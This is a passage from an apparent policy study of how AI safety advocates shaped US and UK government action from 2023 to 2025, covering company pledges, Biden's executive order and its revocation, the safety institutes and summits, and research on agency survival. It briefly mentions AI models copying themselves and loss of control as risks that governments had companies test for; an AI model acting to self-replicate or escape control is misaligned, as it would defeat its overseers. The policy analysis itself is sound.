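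Another Politico report that month covered RAND's part in the executive order, where the evidence of influence is stronger. RAND's head told an internal meeting in October that its analyses had "informed" an executive action he expected the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, later wrote to RAND to demand an explanation. He cited Politico's finding that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" drafts and noted that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to the Senate in September. RAND's spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz's letter is hostile, and much of it is about alleged censorship, but anyone can check his comparison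 with the Senate testimony.

None of this reporting shows that a fellow changed a senator's mind. Alstott's testimony in September may have come closer to doing so, since Republican senator Mitt Romney said that it and other evidence "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

### Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many researchers who study bias, surveillance and labour conditions in AI disliked the pause letter. They argued that it drew attention to speculative dangers and away from damage that companies were already doing. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who attended Schumer's September forum, feared that the focus on extinction would lead to policies that were "fundamentally inappropriate". The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, thought that Congress has so little patience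 for technology that reformers get "one shot". If he was right, senators who spent time on rogue AI would have less left for discrimination.

According to Bristow and colleagues, some advocates reply that the two causes do not compete for the same money and attention. These advocates also say that fixing today's algorithms would be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic if nobody can control tomorrow's, an argument that probably did not persuade the other camp. Bristow and colleagues point out that people on both sides support many of the same policies.

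The US government's actions mostly count against the charge. Schumer's nine forums included sessions on the workforce, elections, privacy and liability, and copyright, and only one was specifically about safeguarding against AI risks. Biden's order dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as frontier models. At the time of the British summit, Harris deliberately spoke about the "full spectrum" of risks (Kinnard, 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, Associated Press). She included threats to individuals and communities as well as threats to humanity as a whole. The Americans who cared most about present harms had their own allies in the administration and didn't lose them in 2023.

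The charge is stronger in London. The Bletchley summit was almost entirely about frontier AI, and Gill noted beforehand that critics objected to its narrow guest list and "doom-laden focus". But Britain had no general law on algorithmic bias even before anyone in Downing Street was worried about extinction. Bias and transparency dominated British discussion of AI from 2016 to 2022, yet successive governments left them to existing regulators. Talk of extinction may have taken over the summit, but it can't explain why governments declined to legislate during the previous seven years.

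### What caused the opening?

The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT opened both governments to AI safety. This would explain why few politicians had taken up advocates' main concern before then, even though advocates had had money, posts and contacts in both capitals for years. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher and effective altruist, said in 2023 that groups like his had been petitioning the British government for years. He wasn't sure they had become any better at it, but he thought the world had got worse.

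Yet ChatGPT's release doesn't explain what officials did once they were alarmed. The British white paper came four months later and did not propose regulating frontier models. The European Parliament responded by adding requirements for general-purpose AI to a bill it was already considering. Most people who use a chatbot that writes essays don't think of human extinction. Somebody had to connect the two for Sunak between March and June, and the new developments in those months were the letter, Hinton's warnings and the meetings.

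That means advocates did much to direct the alarm, but it doesn't show that they could have created an opening alone. Their best earlier success was probably the restriction on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Buchanan had a leading role in it, but both parties already wanted to stay ahead of China, so he was pushing the government in a direction it was already going.

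The remaining explanation is that companies created the opening because they hoped for light rules. They had better access to Sunak than any think tank. The joint statement that mentioned existential threats came six days before the extinction statement, so the extinction statement can't have been the source of that wording. But the companies disagreed about what they wanted, as Altman's and Clark's positions on licensing show. Much of the corporate effort also came after politicians had become interested. Mundie's dinner was in July, after Altman's hearing, and the AAAS fellows arrived in October. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (2024) found that lobbying on AI stayed at a similar level for four years and then rose sharply in 2023. The companies' wishes better explain why Sunak did not "rush to regulate" than why he was listening in the first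 place.

A combination of causes best fits the order of events. ChatGPT led politicians to look for advice, advocates had advisers and a plan ready, and the heads of the companies made the warnings respectable. Public attention explains the timing better than political opportunity theory does, at least in Washington, because the same president had been in office for almost two years before ChatGPT appeared. The change of government in 2021 also mattered because it brought Matheny and Buchanan into the White House before most politicians were interested in the subject. In London it's impossible to separate the effect of public attention from that of a new prime minister, because Sunak took office only five weeks before ChatGPT came out.

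## What did advocates obtain, and who could undo it?

Between July 2023 and November 2024, the American and British governments took seven steps that AI safety advocates had reason to welcome. Neither Congress nor Parliament passed a law to create any of them. Only one, President Biden's executive order, put a legal duty on AI companies, and any later president could revoke it.

| Instrument | What it required | Authority | Who paid | Who could end it |
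|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Eight pledges on testing, security and disclosure | The companies' own promises | The companies | Each company, for itself |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Company reports on very large training runs and computing clusters; many tasks for agencies | The president's powers; the Defense Production Act for the reports | Agencies, from their budgets; companies bore the cost of reporting | The president |
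| US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Nothing from companies; it was to test models and develop standards | A Commerce Department decision, at Biden's direction | NIST, Commerce's standards agency, with $10 million for 2024 | The president or commerce secretary; Congress, through the budget |
| British AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Nothing from companies; it was to test models they agreed to share | A decision by ministers | The technology ministry, starting with the taskforce's £100 million | Ministers |
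| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Cooperation between governments on AI risks | A political agreement, with no treaty | Each government | Any signatory, for itself |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Published limits on risk, and plans for staying within them | The companies' own promises | The companies | Each company, for itself |
| International network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Cooperation on safety science | A statement of intent | Member governments | Any member, for itself |

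### What the companies promised

Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made the first pledges at the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full list. The companies promised to test new models for biological and cyber dangers and for the ability to copy themselves, and to publish reports on their findings. They also promised to protect their model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a stolen model.

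Pledges that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released, so GPT-4 was exempt. Some pledges called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account (Fortune, 2023). The companies said they intended the pledges to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. If no regulations came, the pledges would last only as long as each company wanted.

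The promises made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies made them initially (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024), and others joined later (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each company agreed to define for itself which risks it would consider intolerable and, as Tech Monitor reported, to hold back products if it could not reduce those risks. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments and added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

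### Institutes without statutes

The British taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, still chaired by Ian Hogarth. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers called it "a permanent feature of the AI ecosystem" and promised to continue its funding every year until the end of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, the technology secretary stressed that the institute was not a regulator (Donelan, 2023). It had no say over whether a company released a model, and it could test only what companies agreed to show it. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, ministers later said they would put the institute on a statutory footing, so they evidently thought its existing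 basis was too weak.

The Commerce Department announced the American institute during the Bletchley summit. It said that it was acting at Biden's direction and that the institute would help with the department's duties under his executive order (Department of Commerce, 2023). The order did not itself create the institute, so a president could revoke the order and leave the institute in place, though with less to do.

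The US AI Safety Institute had a small budget. In January 2024, Chuck Schumer and the three senators working with him on AI asked for $10 million for it, according to Akin Gump's *"Group of Four" Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024). The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, gave the same figure for the 2024 budget in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* and said it was smaller than any budget announced by comparable institutes abroad. The Center also warned that Congress had never formally authorised the institute.

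Even members of Congress who wanted AI safety research had doubts about how NIST would fund it. COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding* describes a joint letter to NIST from the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee and its senior Democrat. They complained that researchers in the field tended to cite one another, faced little rigorous criticism and disagreed about basic definitions.

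### Agreements between governments

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. It committed them to work together on the risks of advanced AI but gave nobody the power to enforce anything. The summit's most concrete result was an agreement to produce a scientific report on those risks, with Bengio leading the writers. The British institute housed his support staff, and the government decided in advance that the report would not make policy recommendations.

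At Seoul, ten countries and the European Union affirmed the importance of cooperating on safety research (UK government, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024). At the same time, Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, announced plans for a network of AI safety institutes (Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*). Her department and the State Department then hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco. No member was legally required to keep its institute open, so the network depended on the same national decisions as the institutes did.

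### From the president's order to a company's report

The reporting duty in Biden's order was the strongest of these gains. It rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. President Obama delegated this power to the Commerce Department through Executive Order 13603 in 2012. Commerce passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls.

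Biden's 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports on AI models trained with computing above a set threshold. The temporary threshold was 10^26 operations, or a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters. The law firm Morrison Foerster calculated in *The AI Executive Order* that the main threshold was about 318 times the computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

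A company above the threshold had to tell the government what training it planned, who held the model weights, how it protected them and what its safety tests had found. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, the company had to report only the tests it had chosen to run. It didn't need permission to train or release the model.

BIS sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. In September it proposed a permanent system, set out in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, a company would email BIS about any training run above the threshold that it was conducting or planned to start within six months. BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that then did nothing reportable would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The rule was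 still a proposal in the November 2024 copy that AGORA summarises in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

One official's decision could break this chain in several places:

- The president could revoke the AI order, as Donald Trump did on 20 January 2025.
- The president could also change the 2012 delegation to Commerce. Trump adjusted parts of that order in March 2026, according to Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026).
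- The commerce secretary could raise the threshold until no model met it, after consulting colleagues.
- BIS could stop sending surveys and drop its proposed rule.

A final rule would have been harder to remove, because an agency normally has to publish its reasons and take public comments before repealing one. Congress could also have removed the duty by amending the Act or letting it expire, but that would have been much harder than removing it with a signature.

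Courts might also have undone the order. Morrison Foerster noted that an executive order can bind private companies only if the Constitution or Congress has given the president the power, and left open whether the Act did so here. BIS argued that makers of military equipment were adopting AI, so the government needed to know which models existed and whether they were reliable. Critics thought this stretched the idea of national defence, and the National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called it overreach. Biden had used one of the Act's milder powers, though. According to the legal publication Lawfare, he relied on the power to gather information, not the power to compel companies to put government orders first.

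### Who shaped the texts?

The companies' influence is easiest to show in the voluntary commitments, since no company had to agree to anything. Raimondo's department said she had helped secure the pledges, but nobody can tell from the final wording who proposed each one.

The executive order closely resembles the July pledges. Both single out biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, and the order made companies report on tests they had earlier promised to conduct. This suggests that whoever shaped the pledges also shaped the order, at least indirectly. RAND is the outside group with the best-documented influence on the order, through the recommendations it sent the White House. In a Department of Commerce press release when Elizabeth Kelly became head of the American institute, Biden's economic adviser Lael Brainard called her "a key contributor" to the order's design.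 That was praise for a colleague, and it doesn't identify any passage as hers.

The advocates' ideas clearly reached both governments. Few people outside their circles worried about self-replicating models before 2023, yet the danger appears in both American texts. The British institute made loss of control one of its first four testing priorities, alongside misuse, social harms and the security of AI systems. Hogarth's appointment is a likely route for that influence in Britain. The evidence on Bletchley and Seoul shows who attended and who signed, but not who shaped the wording.

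### Was executive action a mistake?

When Biden's officials announced the July pledges, they acknowledged that managing the risks would "require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". But new laws had to pass both a Republican House and a Democratic Senate. For three weeks in October 2023 the House had no elected speaker, and it chose Mike Johnson only five days before Biden signed his order. Meanwhile, the companies were training new models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) observed that binding rules would take time and that the pledges offered some accountability until then.

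Weak public demand probably mattered too, although it's harder to document. Senators had little reason to fear losing their seats for doing nothing about frontier AI.

A divided legislature can't explain the British choice, because Sunak had a majority in the Commons. The government had come to treat the institute as a reason not to legislate. When a committee asked Michelle Donelan whether to expect an AI bill in the new parliamentary session, she said no and pointed to the government's spending on AI safety, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

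The case that executive action was the best available choice rests largely on Congress's failure to grant an easier request. In 2024, committees in both chambers approved bipartisan bills to give the American institute a legal basis. ITI and ARI (2024), a technology trade group and an advocacy organisation, urged congressional leaders to pass the legislation. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI signed their letter, as did the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety's political arm. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended. If legislators would not authorise a small testing body that the companies wanted, they were very unlikely to have passed a licensing law a year earlier.

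Executive action also produced results quickly. The Department of Commerce reported that within a year of the order it had staffed the institute and recruited about 280 members to a safety consortium. Officials could revise a computing threshold as the technology changed, whereas one set by statute might have stayed the same for years.

Critics can reply that everyone knew a presidential election was a year away. Biden also put the reporting duty in the same order as his policies on civil rights and labour, which made it easy for a Republican successor to revoke them all together. A successor might have been less inclined to revoke a separate, narrower order. Biden's use of the Defense Production Act also set a precedent that advocates couldn't control. Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, later reportedly threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. According to Lawfare, Biden's order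 made it harder for the company to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, although the power Hegseth seemed to have in mind was much stronger than the one Biden had used.

The order still looks like the right decision for the reporting duty, because the realistic alternative in October 2023 was no duty at all. The stronger criticism is that the institute's supporters sought an authorisation too late. In January 2024 its Senate supporters asked for one year's funding. In April more than 80 organisations asked Congress to fund NIST's AI work for the following year, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). The ITI and ARI letter asking leaders to pass an authorisation is dated 21 October, fifteen days before the election. An earlier push might also have failed, given the doubts on the House Science Committee, but it would have come while both parties were still friendly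 and before anyone knew who would run the Commerce Department next.

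## How did access close in Washington and narrow in London?

In December 2023, weeks after Biden signed his AI order, Donald Trump told a rally in Iowa that he would cancel it "on Day One" and would also ban the use of AI to censor Americans, according to The Washington Times (2024). So when advocates won the Seoul commitments and the committee votes for the American institute in 2024, one of the two likely next presidents had already promised to cancel the order, which was the strongest measure they had.

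### Before the election

The Republican Party (2024) repeated the promise in its platform of 8 July. The passage on AI is two sentences long, between a defence of Bitcoin and a plan for manufacturing in orbit, and AI is not in the list of twenty promises at the front of the platform. The party called the order "dangerous", said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and offered free speech and human flourishing instead. It didn't mention safety tests, computing thresholds or the reports that companies had to file.

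Republicans risked little by this. Fortune (2024) reported that month that AI was not yet a top concern for voters. In a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, published by TIME, 75% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats preferred "a careful controlled approach" to racing for extremely powerful AI. The institute favours regulation and the alternative sounded reckless, so the poll probably overstates support for caution. But voters in both parties gave the same answer, so it is hard to believe that Republican politicians were following their own voters.

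Industry was better organised than the voters. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that repealing the order would be good for innovators and that over-regulation would hand America's lead to competitors like China. In December 2023 the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz had attacked attempts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D", a reference to the order's computing thresholds. He also said his firm would support candidates who shared its views.

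The industry won its biggest victory before the election in California, a state run by Democrats. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans. Leicht observed that vocal critics of the bill kept opposing it even after its supporters made substantial concessions. He expected the critics to be more effective next time because they now knew one another and knew which arguments worked.

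### Revocation and the Paris summit

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The Trump administration's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancelled 78 Biden measures, listing this one between an order on COVID vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In its opening paragraphs, Trump justified the revocations by attacking diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and did not mention AI. The White House formally notified Congress in a letter of 17 March to the Speaker, published as *House Document 119-28* (2025).

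Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its stated policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures where the law allowed, and grant every available exemption in the meantime.

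The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's own use of AI. Biden's administration had told agencies to show that their AI tools weren't harming the public or stop using them (Fortune, 2025). Trump's advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan.

Fortune also pointed out that Trump had not said which existing policies were hindering AI. An official who wanted to keep a testing programme could therefore argue that it served national security, which Trump had listed among the purposes of AI dominance.

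Vice-President JD Vance told other governments about the change directly on 11 February, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that restrictions would unfairly benefit companies already in the lead. The Journal quoted him as saying that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He added that safety concerns do not all "go out the window", in a passage reprinted in RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025), but he wanted governments to concentrate on the opportunity.

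The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's closing statement, which 60 countries, including China, had signed. This is weaker evidence of closure than Vance's speech, because a government that took the advocates' concerns seriously could also have refused to sign a text it found vague and unambitious. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the statement called for AI to be accessible, sustainable, transparent and safe, and had little to do with catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity", as CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* records.

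### What stayed open in Washington

The action plan appeared on 23 July 2025. According to ITPro's *Does the US AI Action Plan add up*, it was written by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, David Sacks, his adviser on AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser. In the introduction, reprinted in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), they presented AI as a race for global dominance and compared it with the space race.

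Much of the Plan was what Vance had promised. It directed agencies to find and repeal rules that held AI back and to consider limiting AI funding for states with restrictive laws (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). It called for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under Biden to see whether any burdened AI companies. It also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risk.

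Two of the fifteen headings in the first part of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* cover subjects that safety researchers had worked on for years. One covers research on interpretability (trying to work out why a model produced a particular output), control (keeping a system within set limits) and robustness (making a system hard to trick). The plan says that experts understand the inner workings of frontier systems poorly, and that this makes the systems difficult to use in defence, where lives are at stake. It proposes a research programme led by the Pentagon's advanced research agency, working with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute.

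Under its other heading, on evaluations, the AI Action Plan called for government testbeds, better methods of measurement and meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to share what they had learned. Separately, it recommended that the government work with frontier developers to evaluate national security risks, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*.

Organisations that had supported the Biden-era measures were fairly pleased with these parts. LawAI, a think tank of lawyers who work on advanced AI, welcomed the Plan's recognition that powerful models might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists noticed proposals similar to its own. Americans for Responsible Innovation counted six areas in which the Plan would increase oversight or reduce risk, but feared that two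 other provisions would make AI a more partisan issue. Penalising states for their AI laws could alienate Republicans who care about state autonomy, and limiting government purchases to "objective" language models could alienate Democrats who worry about misinformation and bias.

None of this proves that advocates persuaded anyone, because an administration that wanted to use AI in weapons and intelligence had its own reasons to fund research on reliability. Advocates did have at least a formal way to make their case, since the White House had invited public comments on the Plan and received more than 10,000. The Plan was a list of recommendations to agencies, and it didn't restore the duty to report large training runs. People offering research or tests still had access in Washington, but those asking for legal duties on companies had largely lost it.

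### Why did the White House turn?

The order's association with Biden is the best explanation for its revocation. Republicans had campaigned against "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order", and Trump cancelled it along with Biden's measures on subjects from Arctic drilling to the line of succession at the Department of Agriculture. In the Washington Examiner's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the Republican platform's promise to repeal the order an "unsurprising backlash" to Biden's attempt to act alone on AI policy. The association with Biden doesn't explain as well why Trump didn't then put the reporting duty into a narrower order of his own.

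The departure of the advocates' allies is enough to explain why their access to the White House ended in January 2025. Ben Buchanan and Gina Raimondo left office with Biden, and Elizabeth Kelly left the American institute a few weeks later. Republicans also took control of the Senate, so Chuck Schumer no longer decided what it debated. But Trump had made his promise while they were all still in their posts. The explanation also doesn't apply to much of Congress. Todd Young, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had all worked on AI legislation in 2023, were still senators, and the three Republicans among them were now in the majority.

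Technology investors took some of the vacant places. TIME quotes Trump saying in June 2024 that "tech guys" in California had given his campaign $12 million and had never done that sort of thing before. Sacks, a venture capitalist, hosted a fundraiser for him in San Francisco that month and later helped write the Action Plan. In Paris, Vance, a former venture capitalist, promised fair treatment for "little tech" as well as big tech. Horowitz's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, uses the term "little tech" for the start-ups it wants to protect from regulation.

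The investors probably had more influence over what replaced the order than over its revocation. Trump promised to revoke it about six months before the donations he boasted of, and in the same month that Horowitz said his firm would start backing candidates. The investors also disagreed with one another. Elon Musk, Trump's biggest donor in 2024, had signed the pause letter and supported SB 1047.

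Competition with China gave opponents of regulation their best argument, that any delay in the United States would help Beijing. Critics of Biden's order had warned that it endangered American dominance, according to the Washington Examiner, and R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* concluded that beating China had become the Trump administration's top priority in AI. But Biden's officials also wanted to stay ahead of China, and restricted chip exports for that reason while working with AI safety advocates. So rivalry with China cannot by itself explain why the White House stopped listening to them.

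The rivalry became more vivid when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with leading American ones, but the release came on the same day Trump revoked the order. China probably had its greatest effect on which kinds of safety work survived. The Plan's tasks for CAISI included testing Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

Two scandals had meanwhile damaged the standing of effective altruism. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's biggest donors, went bankrupt in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, two of whose members had ties to effective altruism, dismissed Sam Altman without giving a clear public reason. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Critics could now portray the people who warned about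 AI as dishonest or incompetent.

This probably didn't change government policy much. FTX collapsed before ChatGPT came out, and the advocates' best year followed. The OpenAI crisis came shortly before Trump's promise in Iowa, but he and his party gave other reasons for opposing the order. Neither the platform's passage on AI nor Trump's two orders mention effective altruism. Months after the crisis, committees in both chambers approved the bills to authorise the American institute.

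Leicht describes a more ordinary way that advocates lost credibility. They had emphasised biological weapons because politicians found that danger easy to imagine, which left some officials thinking it was more urgent than it was. When later evidence suggested that the models of the time posed limited biological risks, the advocates who had emphasised those risks most lost credibility. He adds that a law against future dangers is easy to organise against because it imposes burdens immediately without noticeably improving anyone's life.

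### How deep was Republican opposition?

In 2025, advocates disagreed about whether Republican hostility would last. Some thought it would, and that working with Biden's officials had been enough to make a fairly neutral subject partisan. Others replied that Republicans opposed almost anything Biden had supported, but only weakly, and pointed to Republican interest in protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. One lobbyist who had spoken to Republican staffers found they were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks. He thought the party disliked regulation in general, wanted to be seen rejecting Biden, and was waiting for the White House to take a position.

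The Action Plan, published a few weeks later, supports the more optimistic view on research and testing. Trump's officials adopted ideas that Biden's had also supported, once they could present them as their own. On regulation, the pessimists have the better case, though a general dislike of regulation explains the result at least as well as a grudge against Biden does.

The same lobbyist blamed the advocates for part of the backlash. In his view, they should have insisted on sponsors from both parties for every proposal and accepted it if Congress said no. He thought the order was a bad trade-off because it couldn't stop the release of a dangerous model, and going around Congress made it harder to pass anything stronger. A defender of the order answered that a company that must report bad results has a strong incentive to avoid them.

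Bipartisan sponsorship might not have prevented the backlash, and it had not got much through Congress. The licensing proposal and the bills to authorise the American institute all had sponsors from both parties, and all failed. If advocates had waited for Congress, AI safety might have avoided the association with Biden, but they probably wouldn't have secured the reporting duty. A Republican sponsor also couldn't have stopped Trump from campaigning against the parts of the order that dealt with civil rights.

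The best evidence for the lobbyist's view is that the institute, which had Republican supporters in Congress, continued under a new name, while Trump revoked the order on his first day. But the institute had never required anything of companies, and this may have protected it more than its supporters in Congress did. Leicht's criticism that advocates "failed to insulate" the order from politics is also hard to apply, because a president can always revoke such an order.

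### London postpones

Labour took power in Britain in July 2024, which seemed likely to help the advocates. The party had promised in its manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, which Rishi Sunak had declined to do. Peter Kyle, who had criticised Sunak for this, became technology secretary. But in that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, ministers said only that they would seek to establish suitable legislation, and they did not list an AI bill.

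In December 2024 Leicht could still describe Britain as an exception to the general retreat, because Labour seemed to be keeping most of Sunak's commitments on safety. The institute stayed open, and Britain had no equivalent of Biden's executive order for ministers to revoke.

But the new government cared more about economic growth. In January 2025 it adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to build data centres, expand computing power and use more AI in public services. Matt Clifford, who had been Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit, wrote the plan. Buchanan left with Biden, but Clifford remained influential under Labour, whose ministers now wanted his advice on growth.

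A month later, Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. Ministers said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to see exactly what the government disagreed with in the text. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the refusal put Britain's reputation for safe AI at risk.

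Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington, which Downing Street denied. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed Britain's refusal partly because it would preserve opportunities to work closely with American partners. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests more charitably that the refusal, together with Britain's continued spending on AI safety research, may show that the government wanted to defend what Bletchley had begun. The government's stated reasons are consistent with that interpretation, but also with a wish to please Trump without admitting it.

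Ministers left the bill out of the King's Speech four months before Trump won, so American pressure can't fully explain its absence. His victory probably made them more reluctant to introduce it, since the rules would have applied mainly to American companies at a time when Britain wanted their investment and feared American tariffs.

Shared enthusiasm for growth and investment explains some of the change in both capitals, but not why it was so much sharper in Washington. The winning candidate there had campaigned against the previous government's policy. British advocates lost the prime minister who had called the summit, but the party that replaced him did not object to what he had done on AI safety. The institute's staff also stayed in their jobs, as Haas's account of expert influence would predict. Political opportunity theory explains the American case better than the British one. It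 would have predicted more access in Britain under a party that had promised binding rules, but that party postponed them.

Ministers never formally dropped the bill. They had hoped to publish it around the end of 2024, then put it off until the summer of 2025. By June 2025 they were talking about a broader bill that would also cover copyright and take at least another year. The government's update on AI policy in September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill.

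## What makes a public institution outlast the government that created it?

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but the American AI testing institute continued under a new name. Since the 1970s, political scientists have been testing the common belief that government agencies almost never disappear, and their findings depend heavily on which agencies they count.

### How often do agencies die?

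Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal*, compared the agencies inside the American executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Only 27 of the 175 agencies on the first list, about 15%, had disappeared.

Lewis (2002) reached almost the opposite result in *The Politics of Agency Termination*. He listed 426 federal agencies created from 1946 onwards, of which 251 had ended by the close of 1997. His article gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, Wilson Quarterly's summary of his work.

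Much of the gap comes from Kaufman's method. Kaufman compared two lists fifty years apart, so he missed every agency that was created after the first and abolished before the second. Lewis followed each agency year by year from its creation, so he counted the short-lived ones. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the cabinet departments, which may be easier to close. According to Libgober (2020), Kaufman's looser definition of survival also makes continuity easier to find.

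Lewis's sample excluded research institutions and any office too small to appear in the government's official manual, so an AI testing institute inside NIST would probably not have been included. His 59% figure is therefore a reason to doubt that agencies are immortal, but a poor estimate of any particular body's chances of survival.

### What a change of government does

Lewis also asked what raises an agency's hazard rate, the chance that it ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. His model multiplies a baseline risk by a factor for each condition. The risk is about 67% higher when the president belongs to a different party from the one in office when the agency began. It roughly doubles when one party holds both the White House and Congress, since the agency's defenders are then less likely to control either. It more than triples when control of both the White House and Congress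 has passed from one party to the other.

Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. Multiplying Lewis's estimates suggests that a statutory agency under an unfriendly president is still slightly less likely to end than an executive-created agency under a friendly one.

A programme can end while the agency that runs it survives. *After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, found that federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003 were more likely to end or shrink the more the party make-up of Congress differed from that of the Congress that passed them. Lewis, by contrast, found that a new House majority made little difference to agencies unless the White House also changed hands. He recorded only whether control of the House had changed, so he may have missed the effect of smaller shifts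 in seats.

Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studies what happens to reforms after they pass, cited the programme research in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. He put the chance that a new programme dies or changes substantially at 4–5% a year for its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of new programmes would die or change substantially within a decade.

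US executive orders look durable. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, examined nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 and found that presidents had revoked about a quarter of them. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, analysed revocations up to 2013. Her results support the idea that an order is more likely to be revoked when the new president disagrees with it, which is likelier after a change of party. She also expected orders issued under unified government to be more vulnerable, because a president with a friendly Congress has less need to compromise. But about 23% of the revocations in her data come from a single batch in 1986, when Ronald Reagan revoked orders his White House called obsolete or inactive. Leaving these out weakens her main results.

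These historical rates probably understate the risk today. According to *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's on taking office in 2017. On his first day in 2025, Trump cancelled 78 Biden measures, though some of these were memoranda.

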